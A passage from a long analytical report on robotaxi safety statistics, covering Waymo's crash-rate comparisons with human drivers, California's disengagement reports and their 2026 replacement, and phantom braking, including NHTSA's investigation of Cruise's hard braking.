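| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 95% | 58 | 3 |

In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 100 million miles and recorded no serious crashes, while human drivers would have had around 20 over the same distance. The count could still rise, because Waymo marks a crash's severity as unknown when the police report has not arrived by the time of publication. If three such crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90 percent.

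A crash can count in this category even if the robotaxi played little part in it. *Human drivers are to blame for most serious Waymo collisions*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, describes a sedan that fled from the police through San Francisco, sideswiped two vehicles and struck two pedestrians on a pavement. A driverless Waymo was among the cars involved. At the time, it was the only crash Waymo had classed as causing a serious injury. Counting it is fair because the human benchmark also includes crashes like this, but the category has only three events, so this one police chase accounts for a third of the total.

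### The earlier studies and the insurance claims

The Hub extends a series of papers by Waymo's researchers in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. In 2024 Kusano and colleagues compared 7.1 million rider-only miles with human benchmarks and found 80 percent fewer injury crashes and 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes. Their 2025 study covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and single-vehicle injury crashes also fell significantly.

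The pattern has held as the mileage has grown. In the newest release, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while human drivers would have had 404. They had 2 single-vehicle injury crashes, compared with 72 for human drivers. Among the main types, front-to-rear crashes showed the smallest reduction relative to human drivers, at 48 percent.

In June 2025 Waymo removed the police-reported comparison from the Hub's main page because, it said, police in California systematically under-record crashes that only damage property. It kept the results in the download files. The reason is sound, and the under-recording may also help explain why IIHS found such a small advantage in San Francisco. But the change also meant that the main page no longer showed the outcome on which Waymo's lead had been smaller.

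*Where ADS Crashes Differ* tests the pattern without mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types among driverless cars with the mix among human drivers. If the rate of one type falls proportionally more than the total rate, that type's share of crashes must also fall. The results agree with those from per-mile rates for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. However, comparing shares can't show whether the total fell, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

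Insurance claims can be used to compare Waymo with human drivers without relying on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare third-party liability claims, which people make when they believe the other side owes them for injury or damage. These claims take account of fault, which the Hub leaves out. The first study, by Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), covered 3.8 million miles and found that Waymo had 76 percent fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no bodily injury claims.

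The second covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin, and compared Waymo with human drivers from the same zip codes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo had 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily-injury claims. The researchers also compared Waymo with people driving recent cars, from model years 2018 to 2021, and found reductions of 86 and 90 percent, respectively.

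Waymo's advantage appears in police records, in insurance claims and across crash types, so it is unlikely to come from a quirk in one source. However, the insurance studies are less independent of Waymo than Swiss Re's name suggests. Three of the first study's six authors also co-wrote Waymo's 7.1-million-mile paper.

### Who does the counting

Waymo chooses the outcomes, sorts the crashes and supplies the mileage, so critics have asked for more independent evaluations (Quartz, 2026). Peer review only partly addresses this concern, because reviewers judge the method and do not normally recount the crashes.

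Outsiders can do much of that recounting, though. Waymo is legally required to report its crashes to NHTSA, and on the Hub it publishes each crash's federal report number, the outcomes it assigned to the crash, and the miles driven in each cell. In October 2024 it revised its method, partly because two outsiders, Tim Lee and Edouard Hesse, had worked through the data and written to the company. Waymo began counting injuries of unknown severity, which added four earlier crashes to its total. The same revision introduced the location weighting, which favoured Waymo.

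The mileage is harder for an outsider to verify, but a modest error would not change the result much. If Waymo had overstated its distance by 10 percent, its reduction in injury crashes would be 80 percent instead of 82 percent. IIHS, which has no stake in the company, also found a large advantage, although it used the same published miles.

### Which human drivers, on which roads

The human benchmark includes drunk drivers, people looking at their phones and people in old cars without automatic braking. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) suggests that the figures might look less impressive against new cars with modern safety features.

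Comparing Waymo only with drivers of recent cars would shrink its advantage slightly. Swiss Re's two benchmarks imply that these drivers have roughly 14 percent fewer property-damage claims and 20 percent fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general. If injury crashes followed the same pattern, Waymo's advantage in injury crashes would fall from 82 to 78 percent. To match Waymo's record, a group of human drivers would need an injury-crash rate less than a fifth of the average. Sober, attentive drivers might come closer to that than most, but their rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

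Professional drivers may be the more natural comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) attempted that comparison for San Francisco, using crash and mileage data for Uber and other ride-hail drivers. Waymo had then driven only about a million driverless miles under its pilot permit. Waymo says that no public source gives both crashes and miles for such drivers across the full range of crash outcomes, so the comparison has not been made for Waymo's 271 million miles.

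Waymo defends the general benchmark as a measure of how its cars change the safety of the streets as they are today. That is the right measure for a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it is less useful to a careful driver who is considering riding in one.

The Hub covers only surface streets. The human benchmark rightly excludes freeways, since including them would have made it too low for city driving, but this means the result applies only to city driving. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a comparison, so its 82 percent figure is not evidence for or against California's freeway ban.

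### Empty cars

Some Waymo crashes injure no one because the car is empty, on its way to a pickup or a charging depot, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who can get hurt.

Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. This is a good answer, and the figures for people outside the car also support it. Empty seats don't make pedestrians or cyclists less likely to be hurt, yet injury crashes fell by 93 percent for pedestrians and 86 percent for cyclists.

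Empty seats may explain some of the gap between the 82 percent reduction and the 95 percent reduction for serious injuries. Suppose that in half of the 58 expected crashes, the only serious injuries would have been to people in the car that the Waymo replaced. If every Waymo had been empty, the fair comparison would be with the other 29 crashes, and Waymo's three would still be 90 percent fewer.

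Miles driven without a passenger also enlarge the denominator of Waymo's crash rate. Including them is fair for measuring how well the software drives, because the car can hit somebody on any of those miles, but it understates how many injuries a passenger's journey causes. If 40 percent of the miles were empty, an invented figure, the fleet would have 1.1 injury crashes for every million miles driven with a rider, about 70 percent below the rate for people who drive themselves.

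### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has not driven far enough for a meaningful result. Its total is now very close to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's test requires, but the test also requires that there be no deaths over that distance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was turning into a car park, and the impact threw him into the path of another car, which killed him.

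Even if the motorcyclist's death were the only one in a crash involving a Waymo, that would be weak evidence that the fleet is safer than average. For a fleet of average safety, the expected number of deaths over this distance is about three, and the chance of one or none is about one in five.

Waymo offers indirect evidence from a simulation in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. This suggests that the software would not repeat the errors that kill people in Chandler, but the simulation can't reveal errors that only the software would make.

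### Changes of software during the count

The Hub pools crash data from every version of the software that Waymo has run without a driver since 2020. A new version could be worse than the old ones, and the pooled crash rate would not clearly show it for a while because it includes years of good results.

Waymo's growth limits this problem, because more than half of the 271.3 million miles were driven after September 2025. Comparing two data releases also isolates the most recent driving. Waymo's figures imply 156 injury crashes through March 2026 and 183 through June. The cars therefore had 27 injury crashes in 50.7 million miles from April to June, or 0.53 per million miles, compared with 0.71 through March. With only 27 crashes, the 95 percent range is 0.35 to 0.77, so the fall could be due to chance, but a sharp rise in the rate would have been visible. A quarterly total is too coarse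 to reveal a fault in a single update, and Waymo says it relies on tests before release to find such faults.

### What the rate leaves out

Waymo also addresses the danger of cars that stop unexpectedly in the road. It says that its data include crashes in which another vehicle hits a stopped Waymo, and that the human benchmark includes crashes of the same kind. This is true, but it doesn't address the possibility that other vehicles can crash while trying to avoid the stopped car.

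In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got round it, but after 2 minutes and 18 seconds a Honda SUV trying to do the same collided with a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two of its passengers complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison excludes the crash under its contact rule, because nothing touched the Waymo, and also because it covers only surface streets. The contact rule also applies to human drivers, but it favours whichever group stops in dangerous places more often.

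Even when the comparison includes a crash, it doesn't account for what the car does afterwards. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, climbed out of a moving Waymo, which braked hard but ran over his foot. Understanding AI reports that the car then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. This counts as one injury crash, regardless of how long the car stayed there.

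A stop that causes no collision doesn't add to the crash rate, however long it lasts. In March 2026 a passenger in Miami wrote that his Waymo had reached the edge of its service area, braked hard and stopped diagonally across a highway on-ramp. Several drivers swerved to avoid it during the 45 minutes before a tow truck came.

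## California's disengagement reports, 2014 to 2026

Waymo can compare its crash rate with that of human drivers because its cars have driven hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. A company that still tests with safety drivers has no such record, and its crash count reflects both the software and the drivers who intervene to prevent crashes. From 2014 to 2026, California tried to measure these interventions. Every company that tested autonomous vehicles on the state's public roads had to report each year how many miles its vehicles had driven in autonomous mode and how often a disengagement had ended that mode.

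Journalists and campaigners ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. In April 2026 the DMV abolished the reports, saying they provided little information about safety.

### What counted as a disengagement

The rule covered only some takeovers. As reproduced by the California State Assembly, it defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when a failure in the technology was detected, or when "the safe operation of the vehicle" required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car without a driver, a disengagement was a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

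A company had to report a takeover if the driver grabbed the wheel because the car was drifting towards a parked truck, but not if the driver took over to park at the end of a shift. Many takeovers were less clear, such as when a driver was uneasy about a junction and took over as a precaution. The company judged whether safety had required the takeover. Under the same wording, a driverless car that stopped in traffic and waited for a remote assistant's advice was still in autonomous mode, so the company had no disengagement to report.

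The reporting requirement applied only to testing permits, so companies did not have to report disengagements in commercial service under a deployment permit. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026), which announced the last annual reports, lists other exclusions: private roads, other states, simulation and any system below SAE Level 3. The Level 3 threshold excluded Tesla's supervised systems.

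The exemption for deployed cars mattered more as Waymo grew. According to the Assembly's paper, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, 32.3 million of them with passengers. All companies together reported about 23 million test miles in the three reporting years to November 2025, so most of the automated driving in California never appeared in a disengagement report. AB 3061, a bill in the 2023–2024 legislative session, would have extended the reports to deployed cars from July 2025, according to a summary on the legislation tracker LegiPlex. Deployed cars instead remained exempt until the reports ended.

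### How the reports became a league table

Miles per disengagement rose quickly in the early reports. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, went from 785 in late 2014 to 5,318 in November 2015 (eWeek, 2016). Waymo's figure then rose from 5,600 to 11,000 in the reports released in early 2019, according to Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019).

By 2019, the trade press was ranking companies by disengagements. *Waymo Had Fewest Autonomous Vehicle Disengagements in Calif* (Matthews, 2019) put Waymo first and Apple last. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) reported 29,944.69 miles per disengagement for Waymo and 28,520.34 for Cruise. These figures cannot be as precise as their two decimal places suggest, because disengagement counts depend on human judgement.

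The same month, CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles* (2021) carried the warning that the reports were not intended for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology's abilities. The DMV was still repeating the warning in 2026. It had little effect because people who wanted to compare companies had no better data. The companies questioned the data's value, but Claims Journal (2020) described it as the only standardized measure of the technology available to the American public.

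The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025 and more than 9 million test miles. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, used them to criticise Nuro, which supplies the driving software for a robotaxi service planned by Uber. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* (2026) gives these figures:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
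|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Nuro's cars drove an average of 646 miles between disengagements, and if the disengagements came at random, about a third of the stretches between them were longer than 700 miles. Consumer Watchdog misread the average when it claimed that the cars could not drive 700 miles without a human stepping in. In 2024, the year before, Nuro had 103 disengagements in 210,544 miles, or one every 2,044 miles, and chance cannot explain a drop that large. The totals are consistent with worse software, a move to harder streets, or tests of a new vehicle or a new version.

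The three companies' miles add up to 4.7 million, about half the state's total. Driverless test miles make up roughly the other half, at 4.192 million according to the Assembly's paper, so these ratios apparently cover only testing with a safety driver.

Zoox's ratio is three times Waymo's, although Waymo was carrying more than a million passengers a month in California without a driver. Waymo's own ratio was 36 percent lower in 2025 than in 2020, even though it built a driverless service in those years. It is more likely that Waymo had moved its easiest driving out of the statistic than that its software had gotten worse. Once a company is confident about an area, it can run cars there under a deployment permit and have its safety drivers work on new roads, new weather and new vehicles.

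Total test mileage was not a steady measure of activity either. CollisionWeek's *California Reported Total Autonomous Test Vehicle Mileage Down by Half from Previous Year* (2025) gives 9,068,861 miles for 2023 and 4,498,066 for 2024. Cruise had lost its driverless permits shortly before the 2024 period began. The total then doubled in 2025.

### Better ratios without safer driving

The simplest way for a company to raise its miles per disengagement is to drive on easier roads. Suppose a car needs a takeover every 1,000 miles downtown and every 20,000 miles in the suburbs. If it does half its driving in each, it has 52.5 disengagements per 100,000 miles, or one every 1,905 miles. If the company cuts downtown driving to a tenth of the total, the same car with the same software has 14.5 disengagements per 100,000 miles, or one every 6,897 miles, which is 3.6 times as far.

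A company could also read the definition more narrowly. For example, two companies might each drive a million miles, with their drivers taking control 500 times at each company. One reports all 500. The other replays every takeover in simulation and reports only the 50 in which the car would have hit something. The first company's figure is 2,000 miles per reported disengagement, and the second's is 20,000. Both could defend their reading, because the rule depended on what safe operation "requires". Robohub called disengagements a messy statistic because different teams report different things.

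A third method, telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, would make testing more dangerous. Suppose drivers take over 100 times in a year, and in 90 of those cases the car would have recovered by itself a second later. If the company tells them to wait that extra second, the count falls to 10 and the ratio rises tenfold, but in the remaining 10 cases the driver has a second less to prevent a crash. There is no good public evidence that any company gave such an instruction. But companies had an incentive to discourage quick takeovers, and one could have done so without a written policy by asking drivers to justify each takeover.

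Finally, a company could improve its California ratio by trying out difficult manoeuvres in another state, such as Arizona, and driving familiar routes in California. California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) counted 20 permit holders that did no testing on California's public roads in the 2024 reporting year. The reports did not cover any testing they did in other states.

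### Does the statistic reward handing control back?

Many people suspect that automated driving statistics make a system look better than it is when it hands difficult driving back to a human. Whether they do depends on what the statistics include.

A hypothetical fleet drives 1 million miles with safety drivers and meets 1,000 difficult situations. The company can set the software to be persistent or cautious. On the persistent setting, the software handles 900 of the situations and hands 100 to the safety driver. On the cautious setting, it handles 100 and hands over 900. The software crashes in 1 percent of the situations it handles, and the safety driver, who takes over at short notice, crashes in 2 percent of those handed over. On each setting, 50 of the handovers follow a malfunction and the rest are precautionary.

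| | Persistent setting | Cautious setting |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes in autonomous mode | 9 | 1 |
| Crashes after a handover | 2 | 18 |
| All crashes | 11 | 19 |
| Miles per handover, counting all handovers | 10,000 | 1,111 |
| Autonomous-mode crashes per million miles | 9 | 1 |
| Miles per handover, counting only malfunctions | 20,000 | 20,000 |

If a regulator counts all handovers, the cautious setting looks nine times worse. California's old rule worked much like this, at least for companies that read it broadly. The suspicion is therefore wrong about disengagement reports, because they penalised handing control back.

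The suspicion is right about a count of crashes in autonomous mode. By that measure, the cautious setting looks nine times safer, even though the fleet's total crashes rise from 11 to 19. This happens because the human takes over in difficult situations, and the crashes that follow count as human driving. The federal order closes most of this loophole because it would include crashes within 30 seconds of a handover.

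Counting only the handovers that follow a malfunction gives the same result for both settings. This count excludes the 800 handovers that the cautious setting adds, so they don't worsen the company's result.

The cautious setting is more dangerous in this example, but that depends on the safety driver. If drivers crashed in only 0.5 percent of the situations they took over, the persistent setting would produce about 9.5 crashes and the cautious setting about 5.5. The cautious setting would then be safer, but it would still rank far behind on a count of all handovers. A company concerned about its ranking would therefore have had a reason to choose the persistent setting, despite the additional crashes.

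Counting all crashes, whoever was driving, gives the right answer in both versions, but test fleets are small. Over Nuro's 157,561 miles, the persistent setting would produce about 1.7 crashes and the cautious setting 3.0, a difference far too small to detect. Regulators therefore look for events that are more frequent than crashes, and takeovers are an obvious candidate.

### The repeal of April 2026

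The DMV published a first draft of its new rules in August 2024 and a formal proposal in April 2025. Some commenters on the proposal wanted companies to report system failures instead of disengagements. California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) summarises their argument that disengagement reports risked burdening companies with "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations", while failure reports would show the department the events relevant to safety. The DMV agreed and published the revised text in December 2025. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an industry group, welcomed the change but objected to the overall growth in reporting.

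California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) goes further than the comments and concludes that disengagement reporting "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The department wanted data that reflected how the system performed, not a company's operational decisions or "conservative safety practices". This is a fair criticism of ranking companies by their disengagement rates. A company whose drivers step in early is testing responsibly, but the ranking made it look worse than a company whose drivers wait.

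The argument about burden is weaker. The DMV describes the old rule as requiring companies to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the rule's definition covered only those involving a failure or a safety need. If companies were reporting routine takeovers, the DMV could have told them to stop. The difference between the DMV's description and the rule's text does help explain why companies counted disengagements differently.

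The replacement asks for more data, and more often. California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) sets out who has to report what:

| Report | Testing with a safety driver | Driverless testing | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes, in the federal format | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly | Within five days or monthly |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Monthly | Quarterly |
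| Hard braking | Monthly | Monthly | None |
| System failures | Monthly | None | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
| Vehicle immobilizations | None | Monthly | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |

A police officer who sees an urgent danger can shorten the last deadline to 24 hours. A vehicle immobilization occurs when a driverless car is stuck in a traffic lane until a human retrieves it or drives it away.

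The mileage reports fix an old weakness by covering deployed cars as well as test cars, but they still give only statewide totals. A company can therefore improve its rates by driving more miles on easy roads, and outsiders will struggle to notice. San Francisco's transport agency asked the DMV to require mileage by county and large city, so that people could compare safety in different driving environments (SFMTA, 2025). The agency says the DMV declined without giving a reason.

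### What a system failure is

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the regulation, defines a system failure as a malfunction, in the driving system or elsewhere in the vehicle, that prevents the driving system from "reliably performing its portion" of the driving task on a sustained basis. The full term, "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure", comes from SAE's vocabulary. During testing, a company reports such a failure only when the safety driver takes over in response to it. For a deployed Level 3 car, whose user must be ready to drive when prompted, the company reports a takeover only when the user is responding to such a failure. The new rule therefore defines reportable events more narrowly than the old one, but it also covers deployed Level 3 cars, which the old one did not.

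A takeover is clearly reportable if a failed camera forces it, but clearly not if the driver takes over because fog is building up while the system is working normally. The difficult cases are those where the software works as designed but still makes a mistake on the road.

Suppose a car's sensors all work, but it mistakes a row of traffic cones for the edge of an open lane and steers into a construction zone, so the safety driver takes the wheel. This was a disengagement under the old definition because safe operation required the driver to take over. Under the new definition, the company has to decide whether the mistake was a malfunction, and a strict engineer might say it wasn't because nothing broke. The regulation also includes situations where the system's performance is "degraded or inhibited", which supports a broader reading, although a system can misread cones even when it is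 performing as well as usual.

The reporting form supports the broad reading. California DMV's *Dynamic Driving Task Performance Relevant System Failure Reporting Template* (2025) lists nine codes for the cause of a failure: software, hardware, the actions of other road users, weather, road surface or traffic conditions, construction, loss of communication, other emergencies and collisions. Construction work is not a malfunction of the car, so its code makes sense only if the DMV expects companies to report at least some takeovers where the software could not handle the surroundings. A company can still defend the strict reading by citing the word "malfunction" in the regulation.

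This ambiguity soon mattered in practice. The DMV imposed its November 2026 freeway ban because driverless Waymos had repeatedly entered active construction zones. *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Waymo said it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel. Any takeover that keeps a car out of a construction zone is evidence about the problem that led to the ban, but whether Waymo has to report it depends on how the company and the DMV read "malfunction". In June Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, which makes the strict reading hard to defend here. The DMV can also demand details of particular incidents, and it will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates a fix.

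The form has fields for the date, time, place and cause of each disengagement, but none for the car's speed, how much time the driver had, or what would have happened without the takeover. Each disengagement takes up one row, whether the cause was a camera failure on an empty street or a steering fault beside a school crossing.

### Whether to drop the old data

The strongest reason for dropping the reports is that people kept using them to rank companies, the one use the DMV had warned against. Early takeovers lowered a company's rank and easy miles raised it, and Zoox placed ahead of Waymo on the basis of 20 events. Deployed cars were also exempt, so the statistic stopped describing a company's service once the public could ride in it.

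The ratio is a poor measure, but the records behind it are useful. Companies had to report the location and circumstances of each disengagement as well as the totals. A researcher could use these details to see where takeovers clustered, or whether a company kept having trouble with the same kind of junction. Comparing one company's records over time is still imperfect, because its routes and policies change, but it avoids many of the problems with comparing Nuro and Zoox. The repeal ends a series that began in 2014, and the new failure counts cannot continue it because they leave out takeovers in which the driver acted before anything went wrong.

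In some of those precautionary takeovers, the car would have managed without the driver, while in others the driver prevented a crash that would have happened without any malfunction. The DMV's new definition removes both kinds. The DMV could have kept them in a separate category, with a code for the reason and no headline ratio. That would have kept the takeovers on record without hurting cautious companies in the rankings. The hard-braking reports may recover a few of the lost cases, but only where the car braked sharply on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour.

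The new data may eventually show how much was lost in the change. Monthly reporting began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports were due by 30 September. No system-failure figures appear to have become public in the first weeks. The Los Angeles Times relied on crash reports when it reviewed robotaxi safety in October. Its article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026) took its numbers from a dashboard that Matthew Raifman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built from government data. Waymo had 69 reported crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The Waymo was stopped in 82 of the 186.

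## Cautious manoeuvres that cause collisions: abrupt braking and the Cruise crash of 2023

When another driver runs into a stopped Waymo in Los Angeles, the crash is counted the same way whether the Waymo stopped for a red light or for no reason. The same is true when a car brakes hard, with or without good reason, and is hit from behind. Braking is the most common cautious manoeuvre, and it is safe only if the traffic behind can stop too.

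### Why a careful car brakes for nothing

An ADS constantly has to determine whether a sensor signal comes from an obstacle. Steam from a manhole, a plastic bag or a reflection on a wet road can look much like a solid object, so engineers choose how much evidence the software needs before it brakes. If it needs very little, the car will miss almost no real obstacles, but it will also brake for things that aren't there, which engineers call phantom braking.

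Harmless signals vastly outnumber real emergencies, so a small change in the threshold for braking can add a lot of phantom braking. In an invented example, a fleet meets 100 real obstacles and a million harmless signals that slightly resemble one. With a high threshold, its cars miss 10 obstacles and brake for 1 in 10,000 harmless signals, or 100 times. Lowering the threshold reduces the misses to 1 but makes the cars brake for 1 in 1,000 harmless signals, or 1,000 times. This prevents 9 collisions and adds 900 needless stops. If 1 in 100 of those added stops leads to a rear-end crash, the lower threshold also causes 9 crashes.

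The low threshold may still be the right choice, because hitting a pedestrian is usually much worse than denting a bumper. But some of the resulting harm falls on the driver behind, who did not choose the threshold.

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars can also brake unnecessarily. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2024) lists 69 complaints connected with an investigation into "inadvertent" emergency braking. Among the 78 serious Waymo crashes that Understanding AI reviewed, two rear-end crashes may have followed phantom braking. In one, the Waymo stopped for a "potential nearby emergency vehicle" that may not have existed. In the other, it started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights for reasons Waymo did not explain.

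### How much room the driver behind needs

Mobileye's formula for a safe following distance becomes much simpler if both cars travel at speed v and brake equally hard, and the driver behind does not speed up before reacting. The braking distances then cancel, which leaves only the distance covered during the reaction time t, so the gap d must be at least

d = vt.

At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), a driver with a reaction time of 1.5 seconds needs a gap of about 20 metres. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent, whose analysis Cruise (2024) published after the crash described below, most drivers respond within that time to an easily recognised hazard directly in front of them. For an unexpected hazard at night, Exponent gives 2 to 3 seconds, which raises the gap to between 27 and 40 metres.

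If the driver behind is too close, a needless stop is much less dangerous when it is gentle. Suppose the gap is only 10 metres and the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, brakes equally hard and still hits the front car with a speed difference of 7.5 metres per second, or about 17 miles per hour. If the front car had slowed at 2 metres per second squared, the same driver, braking at 5, would have closed the gap by less than 4 metres and stopped in time.

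### Rear-end crashes as a share and as a rate

The California State Assembly's paper states that 58 percent of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. In the study it cites, that figure applies only to crashes at intersections, where cars often have to stop. *Analysis of pre-crash scenarios and contributing factors for autonomous vehicle crashes* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined 197 such crashes. Of these, 116 (58.88 percent) were rear-end crashes, and in 115 of them a conventional car hit the autonomous one.

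A high rear-end share also doesn't show that other drivers hit these cars unusually often. If human drivers are hit from behind once per million miles and have four other crashes over the same distance, their rear-end share is 20 percent. A fleet that is also hit from behind once per million miles but has only 0.7 other crashes has a share of 59 percent. The fleet's share is higher only because it has fewer crashes of other kinds.

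Comparing crash rates per mile avoids this problem. Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates Using Naturalistic Data*, calculated the rate for automated vehicles from California's crash and mileage reports from 2014 to early 2020. For human drivers, he used the study that had filmed about 3,500 people in their own cars, because its recordings include minor bumps that nobody reports to the police.

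| Vehicles | Times hit from behind per million miles | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| All autonomous test cars in California | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, downtown San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human drivers, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |

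Other drivers hit the test cars almost five times as often as they hit human-driven cars in general, but only a little more than twice as often as they hit those in business and industrial areas. Waymo's range overlaps with the human range for those areas. Cruise's rate was far above it, though downtown San Francisco is probably harder to drive in than the average business district. Goodall also found that the test cars were more often stopped than moving when another vehicle hit them. He concluded that when and where the cars stopped at intersections was a more plausible cause of the collisions than how sharply they braked.

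Waymo's recent record looks better. Its rate of front-to-rear injury crashes is 48 percent below the human benchmark. Each two-car rear-end crash involves one car that hits and one that is hit, so a fleet that never hit another car but was hit as often as human-driven cars would show a 50 percent reduction. Waymo's result is close to that, which suggests that its cars almost never run into others, but that other drivers run into them about as often as they run into human-driven cars.

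*Where ADS Crashes Differ* supports the first half of this. In the more serious rear-end crashes from 2021 to 2024, driverless cars hit other vehicles 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers hit others as often as they were hit. If that ratio also holds for Waymo's injury crashes, other drivers hit its cars about 7 percent less often per mile than they hit human-driven cars. This estimate is rough because the ratio includes other companies and an earlier period.

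The paper also acknowledges a weakness in the ratio: if driverless cars brake abruptly and get hit more often as a result, it falls even though they run into others just as much as before. The paper found no sign of this, because driverless cars were stationary in 52 percent of these rear-end crashes, compared with 65 percent for human-driven cars. But a car hit during hard braking is usually still moving, so a lower stationary share gives no reassurance about abrupt braking, though it is better evidence against badly chosen stops.

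### Fault and the cautious car

Drivers sometimes run into the back of cars that have done nothing wrong. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) lists fourteen actual rear-end crashes and two simulated ones, and in all but one of the sixteen, another vehicle ran into the Waymo. In eight of the actual crashes, the Waymo had stopped or was slowing gradually for traffic or a signal. In Understanding AI's review of 78 crashes, another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind in 48. In 24 of those 48, the Waymo was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light, and in only 13 was it moving. Abrupt braking could have contributed to some of those 13, and to a few others where the Waymo had just stopped.

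Blaming the car in front for every rear-end crash would therefore be unfair, but counting only the crashes for which it was legally at fault is no better. *A Study of the Minimum Safe Distance between Human Driven and Driverless Cars* (2020) notes that the driver behind normally takes the blame, with a possible exception if the car in front stopped suddenly. Imagine a fleet with 20 rear-end crashes, 10 at red lights and 10 after phantom braking. Better software could have prevented the 10 after phantom braking, but a count of all crashes gives 20, and a count of at-fault crashes may give 0. If the next software version brakes for nothing twice as often, the number of preventable crashes might rise to 20 while the at-fault count stays at 0.

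Liability claims, which the Swiss Re studies used, probably have the same gap, because the claim usually goes to the insurer of the driver behind. To find the 10 crashes, someone has to establish whether the car had a reason to brake. The company holds the sensor data and also writes the public account of the crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* shows how much the wording of these accounts can matter. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the driverless car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that read only the companies' accounts, and was told to judge by the points of contact alone, reached the same conclusion in 7 of them.

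Both drivers can contribute to the same crash. In December 2025, a Waymo in Phoenix braked and changed lanes after a dog ran into the road, and another vehicle hit it from behind. The Waymo had a reason to brake, but according to Understanding AI, it may have braked suddenly enough to surprise the driver behind.

### NHTSA's investigation of Cruise's braking

In December 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether hard braking by Cruise's cars had contributed to crashes, after three reports of rear-end collisions with a safety driver on board. In each case, the Cruise car had braked hard in response to another road user approaching quickly from behind, which made a collision more likely.

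NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the investigation that August, counts 7,632 hard-braking events and 10 crashes to which Cruise's cars had contributed, or about one crash for every 760 events. Four of the crashes injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA counted braking events that met thresholds such as a rate of deceleration, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". The total therefore includes hard braking for a child as well as for a shadow, and does not measure how often Cruise's cars braked needlessly.

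According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024), in some of the crashes the software mispredicted the path of a vehicle or cyclist close behind, or the sensors became less precise because the other road user was so near. In others, the software responded wrongly to a supposed risk ahead. The recall covered all 1,194 of Cruise's cars in the United States, and the remedy was software updates that the company had already made.

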